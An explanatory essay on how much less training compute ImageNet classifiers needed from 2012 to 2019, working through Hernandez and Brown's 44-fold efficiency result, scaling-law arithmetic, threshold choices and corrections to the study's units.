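# Algorithmic efficiency in ImageNet classification: how much was gained, and at what training budgets

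## ImageNet, training compute and what an efficiency gain means

One training method is more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less arithmetic. A method that trains an equally good image classifier with a tenth of the operations is ten times as efficient, regardless of changes in chip speed or price. Image classification, the task of naming the main object in a photograph, has an unusually long public record of such gains. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching a 2012 classifier took 44 times less compute seven years later. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated from published models that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every nine months. Whether gains like these carry over to much larger training runs depends on how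 steeply each method's error falls as compute grows.

### The dataset and its two scores

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. "ImageNet accuracy" usually means accuracy on ImageNet-1k, the subset used in a yearly competition from 2012 on. It has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes. The classes include 120 breeds of dog, so a high score requires telling similar breeds apart. The competition's organisers rechecked the labels of 1,500 test images and found five errors. They kept the test labels secret, so many published accuracies, including most of those in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), refer to the validation images.

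Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images whose correct label is the model's first guess. Top-5 accuracy is the share whose correct label is among its first five guesses. Top-5 accuracy is useful because a photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mug and a lamp but have only one label. Error is 100% minus accuracy, so 80% top-5 accuracy is 20% top-5 error. Random guessing gets about 0.1% top-1 accuracy and 0.5% top-5 accuracy.

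AlexNet is a neural network with 60 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It is a convolutional network, meaning that it slides small learned filters across an image. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 competition with it, at 16.4% top-5 error against 26.2% for the runner-up. Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a turning point because the vast majority of entrants switched to convolutional networks the next year, so 2012 is the natural year from which to count efficiency gains.

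The winning error rate kept falling afterwards, to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained human at roughly 5%. The later networks also used more compute, so these figures don't measure efficiency. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of the compute used by well-known AI systems, puts a large version of ResNet (the 2015 winner) at about 10¹⁹ operations, some 21 times AlexNet's total. To separate better methods from bigger runs, one has to hold accuracy fixed and count the operations needed to reach it.

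### Counting training compute

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as the addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in one training run. For an image classifier it is a simple product:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{operations per image} \times 3 \times \text{images per epoch} \times \text{epochs}$$

An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. "Operations per image" refers to the forward pass, in which the network turns an image into a guess. Multiplying by three adds the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to improve the guess. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, explains why the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. For each layer, the computer has to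 calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's input, which the preceding layer needs for its own calculations. Each of the two takes about as much work as the layer's forward pass. The factor of three is a serviceable rule of thumb, but it isn't exact because the first layer, for example, has no preceding layer and doesn't need the second calculation.

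OpenAI estimates that training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by multiplying 1.2 million images by 90 epochs, 0.75 billion operations per image, and further factors of three and two. As a check, OpenAI also estimates the total from the hardware. The network trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second. If the cards did useful work at a third of that speed, the total is about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The two estimates agree to well within the factor of two or three that OpenAI aims for.

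The further factor of two is where published totals part ways. Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running sum. Chips often do this in a single instruction, so some software counts a multiply-add as one operation, while hardware makers and many researchers count it as two. Hernandez and Brown's figures follow the first convention. They put AlexNet at 0.77 billion operations per image, which gives 0.77 billion × 3 × 1.28 million × 90, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Double it and the result is 5.3 × 10¹⁷, close to OpenAI's number; slightly different inputs account for the rest. (Anyone who checks their appendix should know that the printed formula leaves out the factor of three although the numbers include it, and that the entries fit the arithmetic as multiples of 10¹⁵ FLOP, not in the unit at the head of the column.)

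The factor of two between FLOPs and multiply-adds cancels when both methods in a comparison follow the same convention. When the totals come from papers with different conventions, a true gain of 1.5 can appear as 3 or 0.75. Henry, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Block-Diagonal Coupling for Resource-Efficient Training of Vision Models*, point out that a standard counting library, fvcore, still reports multiply-adds as FLOPs.

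The product also covers only the final run. It excludes the compute used for failed attempts and for searches over settings and network designs.

### From a threshold to a gain

An efficiency gain needs a threshold, the fixed accuracy that both methods must reach, and a reference method, the older method that serves as the yardstick. The gain is then a ratio:

$$\text{efficiency gain} = \frac{\text{compute the reference method needs to reach the threshold}}{\text{compute the newer method needs to reach it}}$$

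If the old method takes 10¹⁸ FLOP and the new one 2 × 10¹⁷, the gain is 5. A gain below 1 means that the newer method needs more compute to reach that threshold. Hernandez and Brown's threshold is 79.1% top-5 accuracy, which their own copy of AlexNet, the reference method, reached. The halving time is how long the compute requirement takes to fall by half, if it falls steadily. For a gain of G over t months, it is t divided by log₂ G. An eightfold gain in 36 months is three halvings, so the halving time is 12 months.

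All this treats the gain as a single number, but it may vary with compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study of language models, define the gain as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with a budget of C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with a budget of C. The gain is scale-independent if f is the same at every C, in which case one small experiment is enough to measure it. Otherwise it is scale-dependent, and a measurement at one budget holds only for that budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the deliberately extreme example of a method that is twice as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a thousand times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP.

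### The gain as a function of compute

Seeing what makes f vary requires the full scaling curve for each method, which plots error against training compute when each budget is used as well as possible. A learning curve, by contrast, tracks one network of fixed size during a single training run. A good scaling curve takes many runs, because the best network size changes with the budget.

Over a wide middle range, scaling curves often follow a power law,

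$$\text{error} = a \cdot C^{-\alpha}$$

where C is training compute, a is a constant that sets the height of the curve, and α is the scaling exponent, which sets its steepness. With α = 0.20, halving the error takes 2⁵ = 32 times the compute. With 0.25 it takes 2⁴ = 16 times. Exponents that look almost alike can thus mean quite different costs.

Now let the old method follow a·C^(−α) and the new one b·C^(−β). With budget C, the old method reaches an error of a·C^(−α). Call C′ the budget at which the new method reaches the same error:

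$$b \cdot C'^{-\beta} = a \cdot C^{-\alpha}$$

Solving for C′ gives

$$C' = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\alpha/\beta}$$

and dividing C by C′ gives the gain:

$$\frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

The first factor is constant, so the gain varies with compute only through the second. If α = β, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every budget. If the new method's curve is steeper (β > α), the gain grows with compute, and if it is shallower (β < α), the gain shrinks.

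If α = 0.20 and β = 0.25, then 1 − α/β = 0.2, and a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1000^0.2, which is about 4. The same result follows without the formula. A thousand times more compute cuts the old method's error by a factor of about 4. The new method needs 251 times more compute for the same cut, and 1,000/251 is again about 4.

The table starts all three cases from a gain of 10 at 10¹⁷ FLOP.

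| Old method's budget | Gain if α = 0.20, β = 0.25 | Gain if α = β | Gain if α = 0.25, β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 40 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 158 | 10 | 0.3 |

Nobody who had only the first row could tell these three worlds apart.

The C in the formula is the old method's budget. If the gain is expressed in terms of the *new* method's budget, the power becomes β/α − 1, which is 0.25 in the example, and the gain rises 5.6-fold per thousandfold increase instead of fourfold. Both figures are correct, but they are easy to mix up when comparing papers. Choosing a threshold also amounts to choosing a budget, since a stricter threshold takes more compute to reach, so a gain that grows with compute also grows as the threshold gets harder. Erdil and Besiroglu object to single-threshold measurements for much the same reason. An easy threshold makes better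 algorithms look unimportant, because extra compute alone soon brings early models up to it, while a hard threshold makes better algorithms seem to account for almost all the progress.

### Curves that level off

A power law cannot hold everywhere. With very little training a network does no better than guessing, and its error stays near that level for a while. At the other end, error may approach a floor that no amount of compute removes, for instance because the network is too small or some labels are wrong. The usual way to write this is

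$$\text{error} = E_\infty + a \cdot C^{-\alpha}$$

with E∞ as the floor. If both methods have the same floor, one can subtract it from both errors and the formula for the gain still holds. If the old method has a higher floor than the new one, it breaks down.

Suppose an old method has a floor of 20% error and an exponent of 0.25, and reaches 40% error at 10¹⁷ FLOP. It needs 16 times as much compute to reach 30%, 256 times as much to reach 25%, and 160,000 times as much to reach 21%. It never reaches 19%. If the new method reaches 19% at any budget, there is no finite gain to report at that threshold, and just above the old method's floor the gain can be arbitrarily large. Gundlach and colleagues leave their function undefined in such cases. Hernandez and Brown think that a comparison of this kind may yield an astronomical number without much meaning, and they recommend looking at the whole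 curve instead. That seems right, because a gain of 160,000 in this example would mostly reflect the choice of threshold.

Floors also make exponents hard to measure. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) pre-trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another, on a private Google collection of 300 million images. They then measured its ImageNet error after giving it ten labelled examples per class. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted the results almost equally well, because a different floor could make up for a different exponent. An exponent of 0.24 fitted the observed range best, but 0.40 best predicted the results of longer training.

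Their exponents refer to the number of training examples, which is proportional to compute for a network of fixed size, so the range can be used directly in the formula. If the old method's exponent were 0.24 and the new one's were between 0.24 and 0.40, the gain might stay flat or rise by as much as 16-fold over a thousandfold increase in compute. For this reason alone, a gain measured at small budgets and extrapolated with fitted exponents should have wide error bars.

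### Curves that cross

Picture a graph with compute along the bottom and error up the side, both on logarithmic scales, so that each equal step is a multiplication. Power laws are now straight lines that run down to the right. A threshold is a horizontal line, and the efficiency gain is the horizontal distance between the two methods' curves at that height. Parallel curves keep the same distance everywhere. Curves with different slopes draw apart in one direction and meet in the other, and the budget at which they meet is

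$$C^{*} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/(\beta-\alpha)}$$

Which method is better depends on whether the training budget is above or below C*. In the last column of the table, the crossing is at 10²¹ FLOP, so a laboratory working at 10¹⁷ FLOP would benefit from the new method, while one working at 10²³ would do worse with it. The reverse can also happen. A new method whose curve starts higher and falls more steeply performs worse than the old one in every small experiment, and researchers may drop it before anyone tests it at the budgets where it is better.

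Erdil and Besiroglu compare this with ordinary algorithms. Suppose one program takes 1,000·N steps on a problem of size N, and another takes N². The second is ten times faster at N = 100 but ten times slower at N = 10,000, so the better choice depends on the size of the problem. Erdil and Besiroglu find it plausible that some progress in machine learning similarly consists of researchers moving to methods that suit large budgets as those budgets become available.

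In Hernandez and Brown's own runs, the ranking of two networks depends on the accuracy threshold. VGG-11, a convolutional network from 2014, took more compute than AlexNet to reach every accuracy that AlexNet reached. Its efficiency gain at the AlexNet threshold is about 0.7, which is a loss. But AlexNet stopped at 79% top-5 accuracy, while VGG-11 reached almost 87%, so VGG-11 ranks higher at any threshold between the two. These are learning curves of single networks, and a larger AlexNet might have reached a higher accuracy, so the example does not prove that the scaling curves cross.

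### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a chosen starting year. It estimates how much compute someone would need to match today's results with only the starting year's methods. Hernandez and Brown allow this person to use more compute, a bigger network, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". For the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018, they multiply a 300,000-fold growth in training compute by a 25-fold efficiency gain at AlexNet's accuracy (the 44-fold figure includes one more year) to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They call this part more speculative than the rest and suspect that 25 is too low, partly because they saw larger gains in machine translation.

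The multiplication is valid only if the gain is the same at every scale. The 25 comes from runs about the size of AlexNet's, while the 300,000 applies to vastly larger runs. With the exponents from the table's first case, a gain of 25 would grow to about 310 if the old method's budget were 300,000 times larger. With the exponents swapped, it would shrink to 1.07, which is almost no gain.

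## The 2020 study: matching AlexNet with 44 times less compute

Readers can recalculate the 44-fold gain from the number of training epochs and the operations per image for AlexNet and for the model that matched it. A few seemingly minor choices in the calculation change the result by a factor of two or more.

### How the experiment worked

Hernandez and Brown, then both at OpenAI, compared sixteen networks from 2012 to 2019. They trained fifteen of them from scratch on ImageNet with public code, mostly the example models that come with PyTorch, a free software library for neural networks. They trained every network for 90 epochs, with batches of 256 images and the same update rule (stochastic gradient descent, with a momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.0001). The initial learning rate, which sets the size of the steps by which training changes the parameters, was 0.1 for most networks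 and 0.01 for some older ones. To check PyTorch's suggested settings, they tried three initial rates and three overall reductions on ResNet-18, one of the smaller networks, and the suggested settings did best.

The study trained its own copy of AlexNet for 90 epochs and used the final top-5 accuracy, 79.1%, as the threshold. For every other network, it counted the compute used up to the end of the first epoch that reached at least that accuracy. ResNet-50 ended at 92.8%, but only its first eight epochs were counted.

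The original AlexNet paper reports 83.0%, about four points more than the copy reached. Scoring may explain some of the difference. Hernandez and Brown tested each network on a single central crop of every photograph, but they note that not all the original papers did so, and they put a question mark for AlexNet.

The sixteenth network, EfficientNet-b0, holds the record. Hernandez and Brown did not train it; its designers supplied the epoch count from their own learning curves. They also shortened the warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its full value, from five epochs to one. This matters because EfficientNet-b0 passed the threshold after four epochs, before the usual warm-up would have ended.

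### The networks that set records

Six networks, including AlexNet, held the record at some point. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's announcement of the result. The gain is the product of the two factors to its left, apart from rounding. An operation here is one multiply-add.

| Network | Published | Epochs to threshold | Operations per image (billions) | Factor from fewer epochs | Factor from fewer operations per epoch | Efficiency gain |
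|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet uses 2.6 times as much compute per image as AlexNet but less in total, because it reaches AlexNet's accuracy in 8 epochs. The ShuffleNets need 20 and 24 epochs, but they use less than a fifth of AlexNet's compute per image. EfficientNet-b0 uses half of AlexNet's compute per image and needs the fewest epochs of all.

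The epoch counts are whole numbers, which makes the gains at the bottom of the table imprecise. A network counts as taking 4 epochs whether it passes the threshold early in its fourth epoch or at the very end, so the true gain for EfficientNet-b0 could be anything from 44 to almost 60.

EfficientNet-b0 came just under 84 months after AlexNet and needed 44 times less compute, which is 5.46 halvings (log₂ 44), or one every 15.4 months. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all six records gives 15.8 months, and both results support the published figure of 16. A summary table in the paper gives the period as six years, which would make the halving time 13 months, but the dates span seven. Hernandez and Brown did not train EfficientNet-b0 themselves, but the rate is similar for ShuffleNet v2, which they did train. Its 25-fold gain took 73 months, or 15.7 months per halving. Overall, the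 compute requirement fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in efficiency every two years, would have given a factor of 11 over the same seven years.

The pace between successive records was irregular. The compute required nearly halved from MobileNet to ShuffleNet v1 in under three months, while the halving time from ShuffleNet v1 to v2 was nearly four years. With only six data points, the sixteen-month halving time is little more than a fair average.

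### What the threshold rewards

Designers built MobileNet and ShuffleNet for phones, so they wanted to reduce the arithmetic a trained network needs to classify a photograph, not the compute needed to train it. But training on an image takes about three times as much compute as classifying it, so a network that takes little compute to run also takes little compute per training image. This reduces total training compute as long as the small network can reach the threshold without too many extra epochs, and 79.1% is low enough for that.

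The networks that won on accuracy do much less well by this measure. The gains in this table are calculated from the compute totals in Hernandez and Brown's appendix.

| Network | Epochs to threshold | Operations per image (billions) | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 53 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8 | 2.70 | 3.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 15 | 1.70 | 2.7 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 7 | 4.29 | 2.3 |
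| ResNet-50 | 8 | 3.86 | 2.2 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 7 | 11.46 | 0.86 |
| VGG-11 | 12 | 7.98 | 0.72 |

ResNet-50 needs less than a tenth of AlexNet's epochs, but each epoch takes five times as much compute, so the efficiency gain is only 2.2-fold. Wide ResNet-50 needs one epoch fewer than ResNet-50 but three times the compute per image, so it needs more total compute than AlexNet, as does VGG-11. The extra capacity of these networks adds compute but improves results only at accuracies far above the 79.1% threshold.

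SqueezeNet, by contrast, was designed to match AlexNet's accuracy with a fiftieth of the parameters. It does, but its accuracy peaks at 80.6%, so close to the threshold that it takes 53 epochs to get there. The best network for this test is one whose final accuracy is a little above the threshold. ShuffleNet v2 and EfficientNet-b0 seem to be about the right size, and Hernandez and Brown checked this by training larger and smaller versions of both.

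If the threshold were ResNet-50's accuracy, most of the leading models would drop out of the ranking. The record-setting size of ShuffleNet v1 finished training at 64.6% top-1 accuracy, compared with about 76% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50.

### How far the figure moves

The threshold is AlexNet's accuracy at the end of its 90 epochs of training. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 epochs, and the remaining 28, almost a third of its compute, added only 0.3 percentage points. Hernandez and Brown point out in a footnote that if training had ended at epoch 62, they would have reported 30x instead of 44x. The halving time would have been 17 months instead of 16, so it is much less sensitive to the stopping point than the factor is. The same problem affects any reference method trained until it stopped improving, because the last part of such a run always adds little accuracy for the compute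 it uses.

The learning-rate schedule matters more. The usual schedule at the time held the rate constant for 30 epochs, divided it by ten, held it for another 30 and divided it again. Accuracy jumps when the rate drops, so many of the newer networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at epoch 31, just after the first drop, regardless of their other merits. Hernandez and Brown therefore let the rate decline smoothly for every network except AlexNet, which kept its original steps. This change often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4 without meaningfully affecting final accuracy.

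The choice of schedule could affect the ranking. If ResNet-50 was one of the networks that reached AlexNet's accuracy at epoch 31, its gain under the stepwise schedule would have been 0.6, meaning it needed more compute than AlexNet, compared with 2.2 under the smooth schedule. GoogLeNet's gain would have been 1.1 instead of 4.3. ShuffleNet v2, which learns slowly under either schedule, would have dropped less, from 25 to 16.

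It isn't obvious that all this should count as progress since 2012, because a smooth schedule needs no new network design and a researcher in 2012 could have used one. Leaving AlexNet on its old schedule is defensible, since the threshold is AlexNet's *final* accuracy and smoothing hardly changed final accuracies. But someone who wanted to reach 79.1% with AlexNet using as little compute as possible would compress the whole schedule into fewer epochs, which Hernandez and Brown did not try. This might have worked quite well, since accuracy improved so little over the last 28 epochs.

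### The check at ResNet-50's accuracy

In what they call a shallow investigation, Hernandez and Brown also measured progress at a harder threshold, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50. The baseline has to be ResNet-50 because AlexNet levels off at 79% however long it trains, and nobody knows how much compute a scaled-up AlexNet would have needed. The newer model is EfficientNet-b1, the next size up from b0, and it reached the threshold in 71 epochs. They report a 10-fold efficiency gain and a doubling time of 17 months, and they were surprised at how close this was to the 16 months at AlexNet's level.

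The published numbers do not fit together, though. A tenfold gain over the stated four years is a doubling every 14 months, and a 17-month doubling would mean a gain of only 7. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public table of the records, adds a third version. It lists 17 units of compute for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a ratio of 23, and gives the gain as 10 in the same row. (The unit is a teraflop/s-day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.)

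The error appears to be in the 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1. Spread over 71 epochs of 1.28 million images, it comes to 0.71 billion operations per image. If that included the backward pass, the forward pass would take 0.24 billion, less than the 0.39 billion of the smaller EfficientNet-b0. The entry must have left out the factor of three that the other entries include. With the factor restored, EfficientNet-b1 needs 2.25 units and the gain is 7.6.

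A 7.6x gain over four years is a doubling every 16 months, close to the published 17. The match is partly luck, because four years is a generous estimate of the interval. In a separate comparison of the compute needed to run the networks, Hernandez and Brown put the time from ResNet-50 to EfficientNet at three and a half years. Over that period, the doubling time is 14 months with a gain of 7.6x and 13 months with a gain of 10x. Progress at the harder threshold was probably as fast as at AlexNet's, perhaps a little faster.

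These numbers also give weak evidence that efficiency gains don't depend on scale. At ResNet-50's own accuracy, EfficientNet needs 7.6 to 10 times less compute than ResNet-50. At AlexNet's threshold, EfficientNet-b0 needs 20 times less, but partly because ResNet-50 is larger than that easier threshold requires. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to a more suitable size, it needed 2.1 times less compute, which reduces EfficientNet's advantage to about 9. With both families at sensible sizes, the advantage is therefore similar at the two thresholds, although the older family needs about 26 times more compute at the higher one. The evidence is weak because it rests on only two thresholds and on EfficientNet runs by a different team, and because ResNet-50's compute at its own accuracy includes the same compute-heavy last stretch of training as AlexNet's.

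### Where the gain came from

Hernandez and Brown credit the efficiency gain to sparsity, batch normalization, residual connections, architecture search and sizing the network to the accuracy threshold. A proper attribution would remove one feature at a time from a good network, holding its size constant, and measure what is lost. They did a little of this and otherwise relied on what the inventors of each technique had written, while warning that inventors have reason to stress what is new.

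Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network, batch by batch, so that each layer receives inputs in a steady range. Its inventors reported that it cut the operations needed to match the accuracy of Inception, the design behind GoogLeNet, by a factor of 14. Hernandez and Brown tried a few times to train a ShuffleNet without it, but the network did not learn. They suspected that the network needed more careful starting values. The failure suggests that ShuffleNet depends on batch normalization, but it doesn't show how much compute the technique saves.

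Residual connections add a block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction. The evidence for them is that ShuffleNet and EfficientNet both have them. ResNet-50 has them too, and its gain was 2.2, or 4.7 at a better size.

Sparsity means leaving out connections, so that each output of a layer depends on only some of its inputs. GoogLeNet's designers named it as their main inspiration, and ShuffleNet's designers largely credited a sparser version of one common layer type. Hernandez and Brown reason that sparsity therefore accounts for at least GoogLeNet's 4.3x gain. That seems generous, because GoogLeNet differs from AlexNet in much more than its sparsity, and its entire gain comes from needing fewer epochs. It does more arithmetic per image than AlexNet, despite whatever its sparse design saves compared with a dense network of the same shape.

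The best evidence concerns network size, because Hernandez and Brown tested it themselves. They cut ResNet-50's depth by a factor of 1.4, its width by 1.2 and its image resolution by 1.3, which reduced the compute per image by a factor of about 3.4. The compute needed to reach the threshold fell by a factor of only 2.1, so the smaller network must have needed more epochs, roughly 13 instead of 8. But they also judge that AlexNet was already the right size for its accuracy. If so, sizing a later network well preserves its efficiency advantage over AlexNet but doesn't add to it.

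That leaves architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs and keeps the best. EfficientNet-b0 came out of such a search and needs 1.8 times less compute than ShuffleNet v2. Different people trained the two networks with different settings, including a specially shortened warm-up for one of them, so the search may account for less than the full factor of 1.8.

The separate gains also multiply to more than the total. Sparsity (4.3 times), batch normalization (14 times) and architecture search (1.8 times) have a product of 108, about two and a half times the 44-fold gain to be explained, even with residual connections left out. Hernandez and Brown expected something like this and wrote that gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict. Gundlach and colleagues later found the same in language models, where combined improvements can yield less than the product of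 their separate gains. The list of five is a reasonable guess at what mattered, but it doesn't show what percentage of the gain came from each.

### Is 44 too low?

Hernandez and Brown think 44x may greatly underestimate progress in image classification, mainly because a new capability has no earlier baseline. No system before 2012 had AlexNet's accuracy. The first system to reach a given accuracy may have reduced the compute required from an infeasible amount to a feasible one. The 44x figure excludes any such reduction because it uses AlexNet as the baseline, which sets AlexNet's own gain to 1 by definition.

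They think that scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, until it matched AlphaGo at the board game Go could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. Compared with brute-force search, an even older approach, the saving is astronomical. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, published that May, Hernandez agreed that the measured gain is "more like a floor" and suggested that a new capability may bring its own hundredfold or thousandfold saving.

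The logic is sound, but the sizes of the gains are guesses, because nobody scaled up a DQN to measure them. AlexNet's breakthrough also belongs to the years up to 2012, so it doesn't change the 44x figure for how much less compute AlexNet-level training needed afterwards. The argument does apply to the higher accuracies that researchers first reached within the seven years. At 92.9%, the measured gain of 8 to 10 times starts with ResNet-50 and leaves out whatever compute ResNet-50 itself saved compared with the methods of 2012. That missing factor could be very large. Measuring it would require a scaling curve for AlexNet-style networks, extended far enough to show how much compute they would have needed to reach 92.9%. A smaller experiment could measure how much compute AlexNet needs to reach 73.8% top-5 accuracy, the level of the 2012 runner-up, but nobody has counted the runner-up's operations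 for comparison.

Another reason they give is that only AlexNet was heavily tuned for AlexNet-level performance. People tune networks for the best final accuracy, not for performance in early epochs, so tuning the newer networks to reach 79.1% could only raise their gains. Results on CIFAR-10, a small dataset of tiny images in ten classes, are good evidence that such tuning helps. Keller Jordan's *cifar10-airbench*, which was designed to reach a fixed accuracy fast, gets to 96% with 3.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about a tenth of the 32.3 × 10¹⁵ that standard training of a ResNet-18 takes.

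But tuning helps old networks too. MosaicML's *Mosaic ResNet Deep Dive* describes recipes that train a ResNet-50 with one small design change to between 75% and 78.1% top-1 accuracy in under 60 epochs, compared with 90 in Hernandez and Brown's standard recipe. AlexNet's designers also aimed for accuracy, and the 28 wasted epochs show that nobody had tuned it to reach 79.1% with as little compute as possible. Tuning only the new networks must increase the measured gain, but tuning AlexNet as well could increase or decrease it.

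The remaining reasons are smaller. The copy of AlexNet probably had better starting values than the original, which would make the 2012 method seem to need less compute than it did. This is plausible, but Hernandez and Brown don't estimate the size of the effect. The original's higher published accuracy may even suggest that the 2012 method needed less compute than estimated, since a network on its way to 83% could pass 79.1% well before its last epoch, unless the whole difference comes from the scoring.

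They also note that their figure leaves out savings from less precise arithmetic and better use of graphics cards. These savings can be large. In a public contest called DAWNBench, entrants cut the cost of training to ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, and the reduction in operations explains only a small part of that. Such savings make 44x an underestimate of the fall in cost, but they don't affect whether it is right as a count of FLOP, because the number of operations doesn't depend on their precision or speed.

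Some other tasks saw larger or faster gains. The Transformer, a 2017 network design, matched an earlier translation system called Seq2Seq with 61 times less compute, three years later. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero at Go with 8 times less after one year, and a rerun of OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 took 5 times less after two months. These comparisons are rough. The Seq2Seq entry is an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks and uses a lot of compute for a small gain in accuracy. During the original Dota run, the game changed every couple of weeks. The Go and Dota gains each come from one research group over a short time, so Hernandez and Brown place them in a different regime. These results are a reason to expect faster progress on other tasks, but they don't change the ImageNet figure.

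However, the count favors the newer networks in one way, because it covers only the final training run and so excludes the compute used in the search that found EfficientNet-b0.

### Early reactions

Most AI researchers found the number high. Hernandez told 80,000 Hours that they tended to expect a gain of about 10x, when the figure under discussion was still the 25x of 2018. Hernandez also argued that the measure was trustworthy because nobody was yet competing to reach AlexNet's accuracy with little compute. Once people compete on a number, they find ways to improve it that mean little.

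Ajeya Cotra drew nearly the opposite conclusion the same year. Cotra was forecasting when AI might transform the economy and took the 16-month halving time as the main evidence on algorithmic progress. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reprints, Cotra suggests that the figure may be too optimistic for this, because ImageNet is a narrow problem with a clear score that large groups of researchers could optimise directly. Both observations can be true. ImageNet got unusual attention, but researchers spent the seven years competing on accuracy and on the compute needed to run a network. They spent hardly any time on the training compute needed to reach 79.1%, so that measure was safe from gaming.

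Commenters on *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a 2020 forum post that extrapolated the trend to a 160-fold gain over the coming decade, raised a related objection. One argued that a solved task is easy to solve faster because people can work backwards from a known solution, and that such speed-ups may not carry over to unsolved tasks. The commenter added that one could copy AlexNet's trained parameters and skip training entirely, but that point doesn't apply to the study, where every network was trained from scratch. The broader objection is harder to dismiss, since the later designs draw on years of experience with the same 1,000 classes. The post's author later added a note expressing less confidence in algorithmic progress.

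Later evidence favors the view that 44x was low, at least as a guide to AI in general. Astral Codex Ten blames Cotra's reliance on it for much of the error in a forecast that put advanced AI decades too late, and argues that AlexNet's performance was a low bar for which the easy improvements soon ran out. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability is now falling several-fold per year, possibly tenfold or more, compared with 1.7-fold in the ImageNet series. Epoch's rates concern other tasks and far larger training budgets, so they can't show that Hernandez and Brown mismeasured the ImageNet rate.

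OpenAI hoped others would extend the series and invited submissions to its public table for models trained only on ImageNet images. The table last changed on 1 June 2020, less than a month after the paper came out, and EfficientNet-b0 is still its final entry at AlexNet's level of accuracy.

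## How small the AlexNet-level training budgets were

The runs behind the 44-fold gain were tiny, but a wrong unit in the study's appendix table makes them look 86 times larger than they were. Hernandez and Brown label the table's compute column "teraflop/s-days" and list 266.1 for AlexNet. That would be 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about twice OpenAI's estimate for the large ResNet of 2015. The entries are actually multiples of 10¹⁵ FLOP, so AlexNet's run took 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about 3 teraflop/s-days. This fits the study's graph of learning curves, where the labels on the compute axis stop at 10 teraflop/s-days. EfficientNet-b0 took 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, for 4 epochs at 0.39 billion operations per image. The wrong unit doesn't affect the 44-fold gain, because the gain is a ratio.

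These totals count a multiply-add as one operation, while estimates for later runs usually count it as two. Doubling these totals for a fair comparison gives 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet and 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for EfficientNet-b0.

### The same runs on a current chip

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If training reaches 40% of that peak, the chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second.

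| Network | Multiply-adds to AlexNet's accuracy | FLOP, counting two per multiply-add | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ | 7.4 × 10¹⁷ | 31 minutes |
| AlexNet | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 22 minutes |
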